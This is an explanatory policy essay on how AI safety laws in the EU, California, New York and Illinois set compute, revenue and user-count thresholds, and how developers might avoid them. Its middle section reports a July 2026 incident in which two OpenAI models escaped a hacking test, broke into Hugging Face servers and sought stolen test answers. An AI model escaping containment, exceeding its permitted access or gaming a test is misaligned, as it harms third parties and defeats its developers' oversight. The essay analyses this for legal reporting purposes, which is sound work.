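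It is less clear how much ability distillation transfers, or for how long. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A distilled model keeps what it has already learned, so blocking access would mainly hurt later models.

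### Moving effort from training to inference

Pistillo and Villalobos, as summarised by Ansari, identified four ways to build a frontier model while staying below a training compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or use more inference than would normally be optimal. The EU's rule on inherited parameters covers the first three, at least when one developer does all the work, but neither the EU nor California counts inference after release.

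As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Nobody has measured a hundredfold reduction for abilities in general, and the reduction probably varies a lot between tasks, because extra reasoning helps with a hard proof but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

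The developer or its customers also have to use more compute later, each time the model answers. Suppose a company trains a 100-billion-parameter model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^25 and makes up the difference by having it reason for an extra 100,000 tokens per answer. Each answer then takes another 2 × 10^16 operations, so the 1.5 × 10^25 saved in training is used up after 750 million answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, but someone who wants a few thousand very good answers, such as an attacker looking for software flaws, would stay far below it.

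Companies already sell models that reason for longer because this improves the answers. There is no sign that any of them did this to stay under a threshold. The EU could still place such a model in the systemic-risk tier based on its capabilities, but only if testing allowed enough time for its reasoning.

### Not telling the regulator

A developer could also train a model above the threshold and not report it. In the EU, a developer has to estimate the total training compute before the large pretraining run starts, and keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. If the developer fails to notify the European Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

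The Commission has been able to enforce this only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has concealed a model.

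### What an outsider can check today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 possible mechanisms and found that no independent technical system for checking reported training compute existed in the EU, the US or the UK in April 2026. All three relied on figures from the developers.

Anyone can apply the compute formula to a model with public parameters if the developer also states the number of training tokens. The Commission did this for several small models in its guidelines. For another model, it used the published figure of 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, assumed that the chips ran at half their top speed, and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Because the token counts and chip-hours come from the developers, these calculations can expose arithmetic errors but not false reporting. The public has even less information about closed models.

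A cloud company's billing records are much better evidence, and Ansari rates them as usable for this purpose now, but they miss any training that a developer does in its own data centres. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and it was 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests. It becomes less accurate when customers spread training over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

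Electricity use can reveal a large undeclared data centre. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took about 3,600 kWh a day, a steady draw of 150 kilowatts. But climate simulations also use a lot of power for long periods, and no published study shows how often this method would mistake one for the other.

Meters inside the chips would be harder to evade. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

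Even perfect meters would show only how many operations a company's chips performed, not which model they went into. The EU count includes an experiment if its parameters or private data end up in the model, but excludes the same experiment if only the staff learn from it. To tell which happened, an inspector would need the training logs, records of where the data came from, and saved versions of the model. With billing records alone, an inspector could catch a company that reported 5 × 10^24 operations for a run of 5 × 10^25, provided the company had kept its experiments separate from that run. The inspector would probably miss a company that reported 9 × 10^24 for a run of 1.1 × 10^25.

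## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 under Californian and EU law

In July 2026, two OpenAI models left the environment where the company was testing their hacking ability, reached the open internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved 17,600 hacking actions, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Only one of the models had been released.

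Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems.

California's SB 53 was meant for companies like OpenAI, whose revenue is far above the law's $500 million cutoff. Yet the state said the intrusion did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In the EU, OpenAI sent the regulator a report, and lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

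### California's definition of a reportable incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents". They normally have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

| What happens | What else the law requires | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them | Death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
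| A catastrophic risk becomes real | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below either figure |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguable |

OpenAI did lose control of its models, but the third category covers this only if someone dies or is injured. That leaves the deception category, which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, break down into three conditions:

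1. **The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer.** The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But they may simply have used every means they had of solving the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public reporting did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. **The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it.** This condition is probably met. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, but as far as is known it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
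3. **The incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. The intrusion caused no injuries and limited financial harm, which is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion. It did show that the models could attack on their own, but most improvements in AI capabilities add some risk of this kind.

The intrusion may be more likely to meet the third condition than they suggest. The catastrophic risks in SB 53 include an AI system carrying out a serious cyberattack by itself and an AI system evading human control, and the intrusion was a small example of both. Still, an incident has to meet all three conditions, and a company could use any of them as grounds for not reporting.

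The conditions also require facts that only an investigation would establish. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this information, so it makes little sense to require it before a report is due. Until a report is filed, the developer has most of the evidence and decides for itself whether the conditions are met, much like a provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption under the EU AI Act.

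A report would have given the state little information, since the law requires little more than the date and a short summary. The public would probably not have seen it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words, so a company that escapes the reporting duty in one of these states is likely to escape it in all three.

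### Whether the compute line was to blame

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has instead said that the intrusion fell outside the rules because California relies on a compute threshold alone. He could be right about the two models, because the law's deception category applies only to a "frontier model", one above the 10^26 threshold, and OpenAI has not published a compute figure for either. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported outside estimates that put some of OpenAI's models above the threshold, but those were earlier models, and training has become more efficient since.

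None of the other accounts cites compute as the obstacle. Arnold and Llerena call both models frontier models and say the obstacle is the definition of an incident. The state's reference to a reporting threshold also seems to be about the incident rather than the models' training.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident would have been enough alone to exclude the intrusion. If both models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 covered them, but the incident still had to fit one of the definition's four categories. If they took 5 × 10^25, the intrusion was outside the law both because the models were below the compute threshold and because the incident didn't fit the definition. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic wants, would remove only the first obstacle. McCandlish's point would matter more if California broadened the definition but kept the current threshold, because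 an incident could then clearly meet the definition and still fall outside the law if the model was trained with too little compute.

SB 53 could cover the second model even though it was unreleased, because the law applies from the start of training and none of the four categories requires a model to be on sale. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the emergency services office that receives the summaries.

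That duty is to summarise "any" assessment, so a company that makes none has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on an assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it. Skipping an assessment for that reason would be gaming, though nobody has accused OpenAI of doing so.

### The conditions in the EU AI Act

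OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required even this one. Whether it did depends on several conditions.

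**The company must provide a model with systemic risk.** This condition is easier to meet than California's equivalent because the EU's compute threshold is lower and a model can also qualify based on its capabilities.

**The model must be on the EU market.** One of OpenAI's two models was public, so this condition was probably met in July. An incident involving only an unreleased model would be harder to classify, because a hacking test may not be the kind of internal use that the Commission treats as meeting this condition. A regulator could reply that Article 55 requires a provider to report "serious incidents" and does not say that the released model must have caused them.

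**An AI system must have led to a serious outcome, directly or indirectly.** DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, lists the four outcomes in the Act's definition:

- *Death or serious harm to someone's health.* There is no sign of either.
- *Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.* Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it would be a stretch to call it critical infrastructure, and nothing suggests that the disruption was irreversible.
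- *A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.* This might apply if the models had reached personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.
- *Serious harm to property or the environment.* This probably depends on whether compromised servers and stolen data count as harmed property, and on how much harm is "serious".

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The case for reporting the July intrusion therefore seems to depend on the last two outcomes. They are much less demanding than California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, but one of them still has to occur. If a model escaped the same way next year and an engineer disconnected it before it entered anyone's servers, the safety failure would be just as informative, but none of the four outcomes would have occurred.

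**Article 55 requires the company to report without undue delay but sets no number of days.** act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the report should also cover possible corrective measures. The Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a company that is unsure whether it must report can do so at little legal risk. That may be why OpenAI filed a report that it possibly wasn't required to file.

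A later incident showed how far reporting depends on the company's own judgement. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had submitted no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presented the missing report as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledged that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

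The EU can also request information about an incident without relying on the company to decide that it was serious. In October the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion and to Anthropic about its three cases, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all.

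### OpenAI's request and California's response

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

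That definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion closely, but it would miss a model that sabotages its own developer, or one that shuts down a hospital's computers without exposing any data. The request is also mainly about monitoring, so unless California changed the four reporting categories too, a developer might have to watch for such an intrusion without having to report it to the state.

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted the original version, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers, a way to shut models down in an emergency, and clearer liability for harm. An auditor might have noticed that the test environment was insecure, but no published account establishes that.

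Darren Kimura, a chief executive in the industry, was skeptical of OpenAI's request. He said stricter rules could protect its lead, because a large company can absorb costs that might overwhelm its competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI's own account supports his point about cost, since it said its new safeguards had taken substantial engineering work, used a meaningful amount of compute and delayed its research.

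The objection is stronger against mandatory monitoring and security than against reporting, because almost any company can afford to send the state a date and a summary. SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds also exempt most small developers. If OpenAI's motive is self-interested, that is a reason to be careful about letting it define which incidents count, though it wouldn't make the proposal wrong.

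On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including expanding reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The recommendations, published two months later, include wider incident reporting, independent testing during training as well as deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also propose baseline standards for all AI developers, which would strengthen Kimura's objection because small companies would no longer be exempt.

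These changes were still proposals in late November. Newsom needed legislative leaders to agree before he could call a special session, as Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported on the 26th. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

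### A coverage gap, and what would have closed it

California's law failed because of a coverage gap. There is no sign of gaming, because OpenAI made the intrusion public and reported it to the EU. Lawmakers had considered that a developer might lose control of a model, but they chose to require a report only if somebody was hurt. That exclusion was in the text from the start, so drift did not cause it, even though few people in 2025 expected models to do this so soon. Drift would be a second, separate failure if the two models turn out to have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

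Most of the five triggers would not have helped. The Article 6(1) trigger doesn't apply, because a general-purpose model in a hacking test isn't part of a product such as a lift. A trigger based on user numbers wouldn't apply either, because the unreleased model had no public users. OpenAI was well above the revenue threshold, which put the company in the strict tier but didn't make the incident reportable. A capability trigger comes closest, since OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability that led to the intrusion. But the intrusion happened during the test, so a duty that started only after the results were in would have come too late. The developer would have to secure the test on the assumption that the model already had the dangerous capability.

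For reporting, the simplest fix is a different definition of an incident:

| Possible change to SB 53 | Would the intrusion have been reportable? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the compute line to 10^25 | No, or only arguably | Leaves the four categories as they are |
| Drop the injury requirement for loss of control | Yes | "Loss of control" is hard to define |
| Add OpenAI's definition to the reportable incidents | Yes | Misses incidents without a threat to another organisation's confidential data |
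| Cover unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures, as Arnold and Llerena suggest | Yes | The company judges what was unexpected |

A wider definition would produce more reports, many of them about minor incidents. Arnold and Llerena think this is acceptable if each report is short, and would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. They would also let an agency revise the definition by regulation and investigate when a report leaves questions open. Without the power to investigate, the state would have to rely on whatever the company chose to include.

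## Revenue as a trigger

California, New York and Illinois all reserve their strictest AI safety duties for companies with more than $500 million a year in revenue. Revenue thresholds made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI earns far more than any threshold lawmakers have set. They matter more for developers that are young, small or owned by another company.

### How California's line works

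The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A company is a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model above the law's compute threshold. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Gross revenue is what a company earns before it subtracts costs, so a developer that loses billions can still count as large. The figure covers the whole business, not just AI. An *affiliate* is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, even through a chain of other companies. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes large on 1 January 2028.

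Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, with details such as the supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who raise serious concerns. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, use outside assessors and protect unreleased models from theft. They must summarise their risk assessments and give safety staff an anonymous way to report problems.

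SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. One that hides a critical safety incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A smaller frontier developer that does the same also breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no penalty for it.

The $500 million figure was a political compromise. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, legislators raised it from $100 million to address opposition. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million.

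### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally used a threshold of $100 million in total spending on compute for frontier models to determine which developers it singled out, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains. Later amendments, which Rijo reports the governor signed in March 2026, replaced this with California's revenue threshold, according to Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

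Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

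| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Additional duties for large developers | None | Ownership statement every two years; share of the regulator's costs | Ownership statement every year; share of the regulator's costs; yearly audit |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |
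| Does the law define a "person" to include joint ventures and groups acting together? | No | Yes | Yes |

All three use the same revenue figure, accounting year and definition of an affiliate. In Illinois, a company that has just become large gets at least 90 days before the audit duty begins.

### Reasons for using revenue

A revenue threshold exempts small companies from stricter oversight. Bommasani and colleagues accept that this makes sense if lawmakers want to encourage start-ups, and mention a US labour law that exempts many businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from record-keeping duties.

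Revenue is also a rough measure of a company's ability to pay for compliance. Suppose a safety framework and an audit cost $2 million a year. That is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but 20 per cent for one with revenue of $10 million. Without an exemption for smaller companies, the law could protect the biggest developers from new competitors.

Outside accountants often check revenue, and a company that inflates or hides it risks trouble with investors and tax authorities. This makes revenue harder to fake than the headcounts that French employers declare. But SB 53 doesn't define "gross revenues", require an audited figure or make developers report their revenue to the state. A company whose accounts run from July to June has to calculate a separate total for the calendar year. Many AI developers are private companies that don't publish their accounts.

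### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that regulation should mainly target the company rather than the model.

Many of the duties in SB 53 already concern the company as a whole. Security against theft, internal governance and whistleblower protection depend on how a developer runs its business, and one set of procedures may serve many models. It is also harder for a developer to shrink itself every few months than to plan each new model to stay under a compute threshold.

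SB 53 only partly regulates the company as a whole. A company becomes subject to the law by training one model above the compute threshold, and its framework then has to cover only its "frontier models", the ones above that threshold. A large developer could therefore leave out a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, even if it was the company's most capable. A rule that applied to all of the company's AI work would include it.

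Revenue is only one possible trigger for a company-based rule. New York's original threshold was based on how much a developer spent on training, which is more closely related to what the developer is building than its revenue is.

### What a revenue line misses

Three months before SB 53 became law, Bommasani and colleagues advised against generic thresholds based on the developer. They argued that small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly dangerous models, and that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may be relatively small by headcount. Such thresholds can also cover huge companies from other industries that are only exploring AI.

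DeepSeek is a better example of the general problem than of a fault in SB 53. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below California's compute threshold, so the model would be excluded regardless of DeepSeek's revenue. DeepSeek also shares a controlling owner with a hedge fund, High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would count towards the $500 million revenue threshold.

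A laboratory funded by investment is a clearer case. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a model above the compute threshold, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, even though it could easily afford an audit.

*More on SB 53*, a blog post written while the bill was before the legislature, argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean start-up trains it. The post criticizes the whole bill, but this objection is hard to rebut if the aim is to reduce catastrophic risk. Its other objection, about false positives, seems weaker. It cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. None of them becomes a large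 frontier developer without training a frontier model, and the post itself predicts that nearly all of them will license one instead.

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require another law. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a large developer to cover "well-resourced" ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes which companies to cover as one of the design choices California still faces. A laboratory with billions from investors is well-resourced in the ordinary sense, so the department would have grounds to propose counting funding or spending as well as revenue.

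### Three developers with equally capable models

Suppose three developers each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and release it in all three states in 2028. The models are equally capable. The companies differ in their finances and owners:

- Alder is independent and earned $3 billion in 2027 by selling access to its models.
- Birch is independent and has $5 billion from investors. It gives its model away, and earned $20 million in 2027 from consulting.
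- Cedar earned nothing in 2027. A retailer with $40 billion in annual sales owns 80 per cent of it.

| Duty in 2028 | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summarise risk assessments | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pay for a yearly audit (Illinois) | Yes | No | Yes |
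| Disclose owners and share the regulator's costs (New York and Illinois) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fine for hiding a first incident | Up to $1 million in each state | None | Up to $1 million in each state |

Cedar earns less than Birch but has all of Alder's duties, because the retailer's sales count as well. If the retailer had owned only 30 per cent of Cedar throughout and had no other means of control, Cedar would have the same duties as Birch.

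### Moving the model to another company

The affiliate clause blocks the simplest way to avoid the revenue threshold. If Alder moves its laboratory into a new subsidiary with no revenue, Alder's $3 billion still counts because Alder controls the subsidiary. Adding a holding company above them or shell companies between them doesn't change this.

The clause no longer applies once control ends, and none of the three laws defines control. Alder could spin off the laboratory by giving the laboratory's shares to its own shareholders. If no shareholder controls both companies, they are no longer affiliates, even though the same people own them. The laws also don't make clear whether Alder's revenue would still count for the year in which the two separated. But avoiding a few reports and an audit isn't worth losing control of Alder's most valuable asset.

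Selling a finished model may be easier. In all three laws, a frontier developer is a company that trains a model or starts to train it. Read literally, this definition excludes a company that buys a trained model and offers it to the public unchanged. The seller would have to publish its report at the time of the sale, because giving the model to another company for use counts as deployment, but the buyer would have no duty to report anything that went wrong later. New York and Illinois require a large developer to file a new ownership statement when a frontier model changes hands, which could alert the regulator. California has no such rule, but SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, so a sale between friendly companies might not get around the law.

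### Earning less, or earning it later

Delaying revenue is much cheaper than restructuring. Accountants generally record subscription revenue as customers receive the service, not when they pay, so a developer can move revenue into the next year by starting contracts in January instead of December.

Suppose a fast-growing developer expects to earn $510 million in 2027 and $1.5 billion in 2028. If it delays $15 million of the 2027 revenue by a few weeks, its 2027 total falls to $495 million, and it doesn't count as large until January 2029. It loses almost nothing and gains a year without the framework, the audit or the fines. It can't do this again in 2028, but a developer growing that fast may train several new models in the meantime.

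Licensing can also lower a developer's revenue without reducing the use of its model. If customers pay $800 million a year for access, a developer that sells to them directly records all of it. If the developer instead licenses the model to a cloud company that handles the sales and keeps half the money, the developer may record only $400 million. The affiliate clause doesn't add the cloud company's share, because neither company controls the other. Developers often make such deals for ordinary commercial reasons, though, and few would give up $400 million a year just to avoid these duties.

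### Outsourcing and joint ventures

*More on SB 53* says that a big company can stay out of the strict tier by customising another developer's model instead of training its own. A commenter on the post disputes this, because SB 53's compute total includes the original training run. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", which seems to support the post.

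The post also warns that thresholds like this favour large buyers who outsource regulated work to smaller, exempt companies. A bank might pay a start-up to train a frontier model. The start-up wouldn't be the bank's affiliate, so the bank's revenue wouldn't count towards the start-up's. But a regulator could argue that the bank "initiated the training" and is therefore itself a frontier developer.

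If two large companies each own half of a joint venture and neither controls it alone, they could argue that it has no affiliates under the affiliate clause and that their own revenue therefore doesn't count. SB 53 doesn't specifically address this arrangement. The New York and Illinois definitions of a "person" include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so a regulator could try to treat the venture and both partners as one developer.

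Regulators might struggle to notice any of these arrangements. Ownership statements would help reveal hidden affiliates, but only large developers have to file them, so a company that wrongly considers itself small files nothing. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so outsiders can at least look for missing names.

### Evidence from older revenue lines

These laws are too new to provide much evidence of avoidance. A developer's status under SB 53 in 2026 depends on its 2025 revenue, and the governor signed the law only three months before that year ended. Companies' first full year to plan their revenue around the law is 2026, which determines their status in 2027. New York's revenue threshold doesn't apply until January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

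The leading developers' revenue is too far above $500 million for them to get under the threshold by delaying contracts. A company about to cross it for the first time is more likely to try. A rich laboratory with few customers has no need to, because its revenue is already below the threshold.

Tax law has used revenue thresholds for much longer. British businesses must register for value added tax once their taxable turnover passes a set figure, and an unusually large number have turnover just below it. An owner may also try to stay below the threshold by splitting one business into several, for example by running a pub's bar and kitchen as separate firms. The Value Added Tax Act 1994 allows the tax authority to treat artificially separated businesses as one, based on their financial, economic and organisational links. This power is broader than an affiliate clause that depends on control.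 A US state with a similar power could add a former parent company's revenue to that of a spun-off AI laboratory if the two still shared staff, chips and customers.

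## User counts as a trigger

A threshold based on users would catch a developer that a revenue threshold misses because it gives its model away, since such a developer can have tens of millions of users and almost no revenue. The best-documented user threshold is in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. When a service averages at least 45 million active users a month in the EU, about 10 per cent of the population, the European Commission designates it as a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine".

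According to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, a designated company must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, harm to minors and threats to elections. It must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data, keep a public archive of its adverts and pay the European Commission an annual fee. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. By late July 2026 the Commission had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million, according to its list of designated services.

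### Who counts and who does the counting

The DSA calls a user an "active recipient". On a platform, this is anyone who posts something or is exposed to what others have posted. On a search engine, it is anyone who enters a query and sees the results. People count even if they have no account and buy nothing. Courthouse News reported that, under a 2025 ruling, seeing a product page is enough.

Each company counts its own users and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, must publish the average at least once every six months. Under the DSA's preamble, companies should, where possible, count someone who uses both a phone and a laptop only once, and they may leave out bots, but they don't have to track individuals. If 30 million people use a site on an average of 1.5 devices each, counting devices gives 45 million. The result can also depend heavily on how a company handles visitors who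 don't log in. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and, separately, 132.5 million logged-out visits.

Under Article 33, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, the Commission can ask a company how it calculated its user count, and can designate a service based on other information. The Commission's list gives Pornhub's count as "above 45" million and marks that figure as the Commission's own.

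A designation ends if the service stays below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year. The Commission designated Stripchat, a pornography site, in December 2023 and removed the designation in May 2025 for this reason. Its owner kept contesting the original designation, which the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld in October 2026 (Baldari, *Il Tribunale UE conferma*, 2026). The company had also challenged the legality of the threshold rule, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026).

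### Telegram's missing number

In February 2024 Telegram, a messaging app that also hosts public channels, reported about 41 million monthly users in the EU. Growth of 10 per cent would have taken it over the threshold of 45 million. In August 2024, when the next figure was due, Telegram said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. Its founder, Pavel Durov, had meanwhile announced that the app had grown from 900 million to 950 million users worldwide. Commission officials doubted the EU figure and began to examine it themselves.

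More than two years later, Telegram was still not in the strict tier. It was not on the Commission's list of 24 July 2026, and the Commission added only ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August. Nobody has publicly established that Telegram undercounted its users.

A low figure may be legitimate, because the DSA's rules for platforms cover content that a service makes available to the public, so a person who uses Telegram only to message friends doesn't count. Telegram has argued that only some "non-essential" parts of its service could qualify as a platform. But only Telegram's own records show how many people open a public channel, so an outsider can't check whether it has excluded the right users. French employers who declared 49 employees were in a similar position, but researchers could eventually compare their declarations with payroll records.

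Other services also give no figure. Pexels, a stock photo site, reports only that it averaged "below 45 million" users in the first half of 2026. There is no reason to suspect Pexels of gaming the threshold, but leaving out the figure makes gaming harder to detect. A bunching study relies on counting the services that report 43 or 44 million users, so it can't include those that report only which side of the threshold they are on.

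### WhatsApp and Zalando

The European Commission designated WhatsApp as a Very Large Online Platform on 26 January 2026 because one feature, Channels, had passed 45 million EU users. Channels lets an organisation or a celebrity broadcast to a large audience. *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (European Commission, 2026) calls the app a "hybrid service" and explains that private messages and calls remain outside the definition of a platform. The Commission's list now gives WhatsApp 51.7 million users, a figure that covers only Channels.

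Dividing a service this way fits the purpose of the law, since a public broadcast can spread illegal content much further than a private chat. But a company's design decisions then affect its count. A company near the threshold could move some public features into large invitation-only groups, and its count would fall even if the same people saw the same posts. That would be gaming if the groups were private only in name. There is no sign that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, tried this.

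Zalando, a German online fashion shop, also wanted its service divided, but couldn't show where to divide it. It sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer goods through its Partner Programme. Only the second part is a platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people a month used the site, and Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count.

The General Court rejected Zalando's figure of 30 million users in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando had based that figure on the partners' share of sales by value, but under the law everyone exposed to the partners' information counts. Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen that information, partly because some product pages looked the same whoever the seller was. The Commission was therefore entitled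 to count all 83 million.

A share of sales is a poor measure of how many people see partners' goods, as a rough calculation shows. Thirty million is about 36 per cent of 83 million. If each product page has a 36 per cent chance of showing a partner's goods, a visitor who looks at two pages has a 59 per cent chance of seeing at least one, which implies about 49 million people. After five pages the chance is 89 per cent, or about 74 million people. Shoppers don't choose pages at random, but most look at far more products than they buy.

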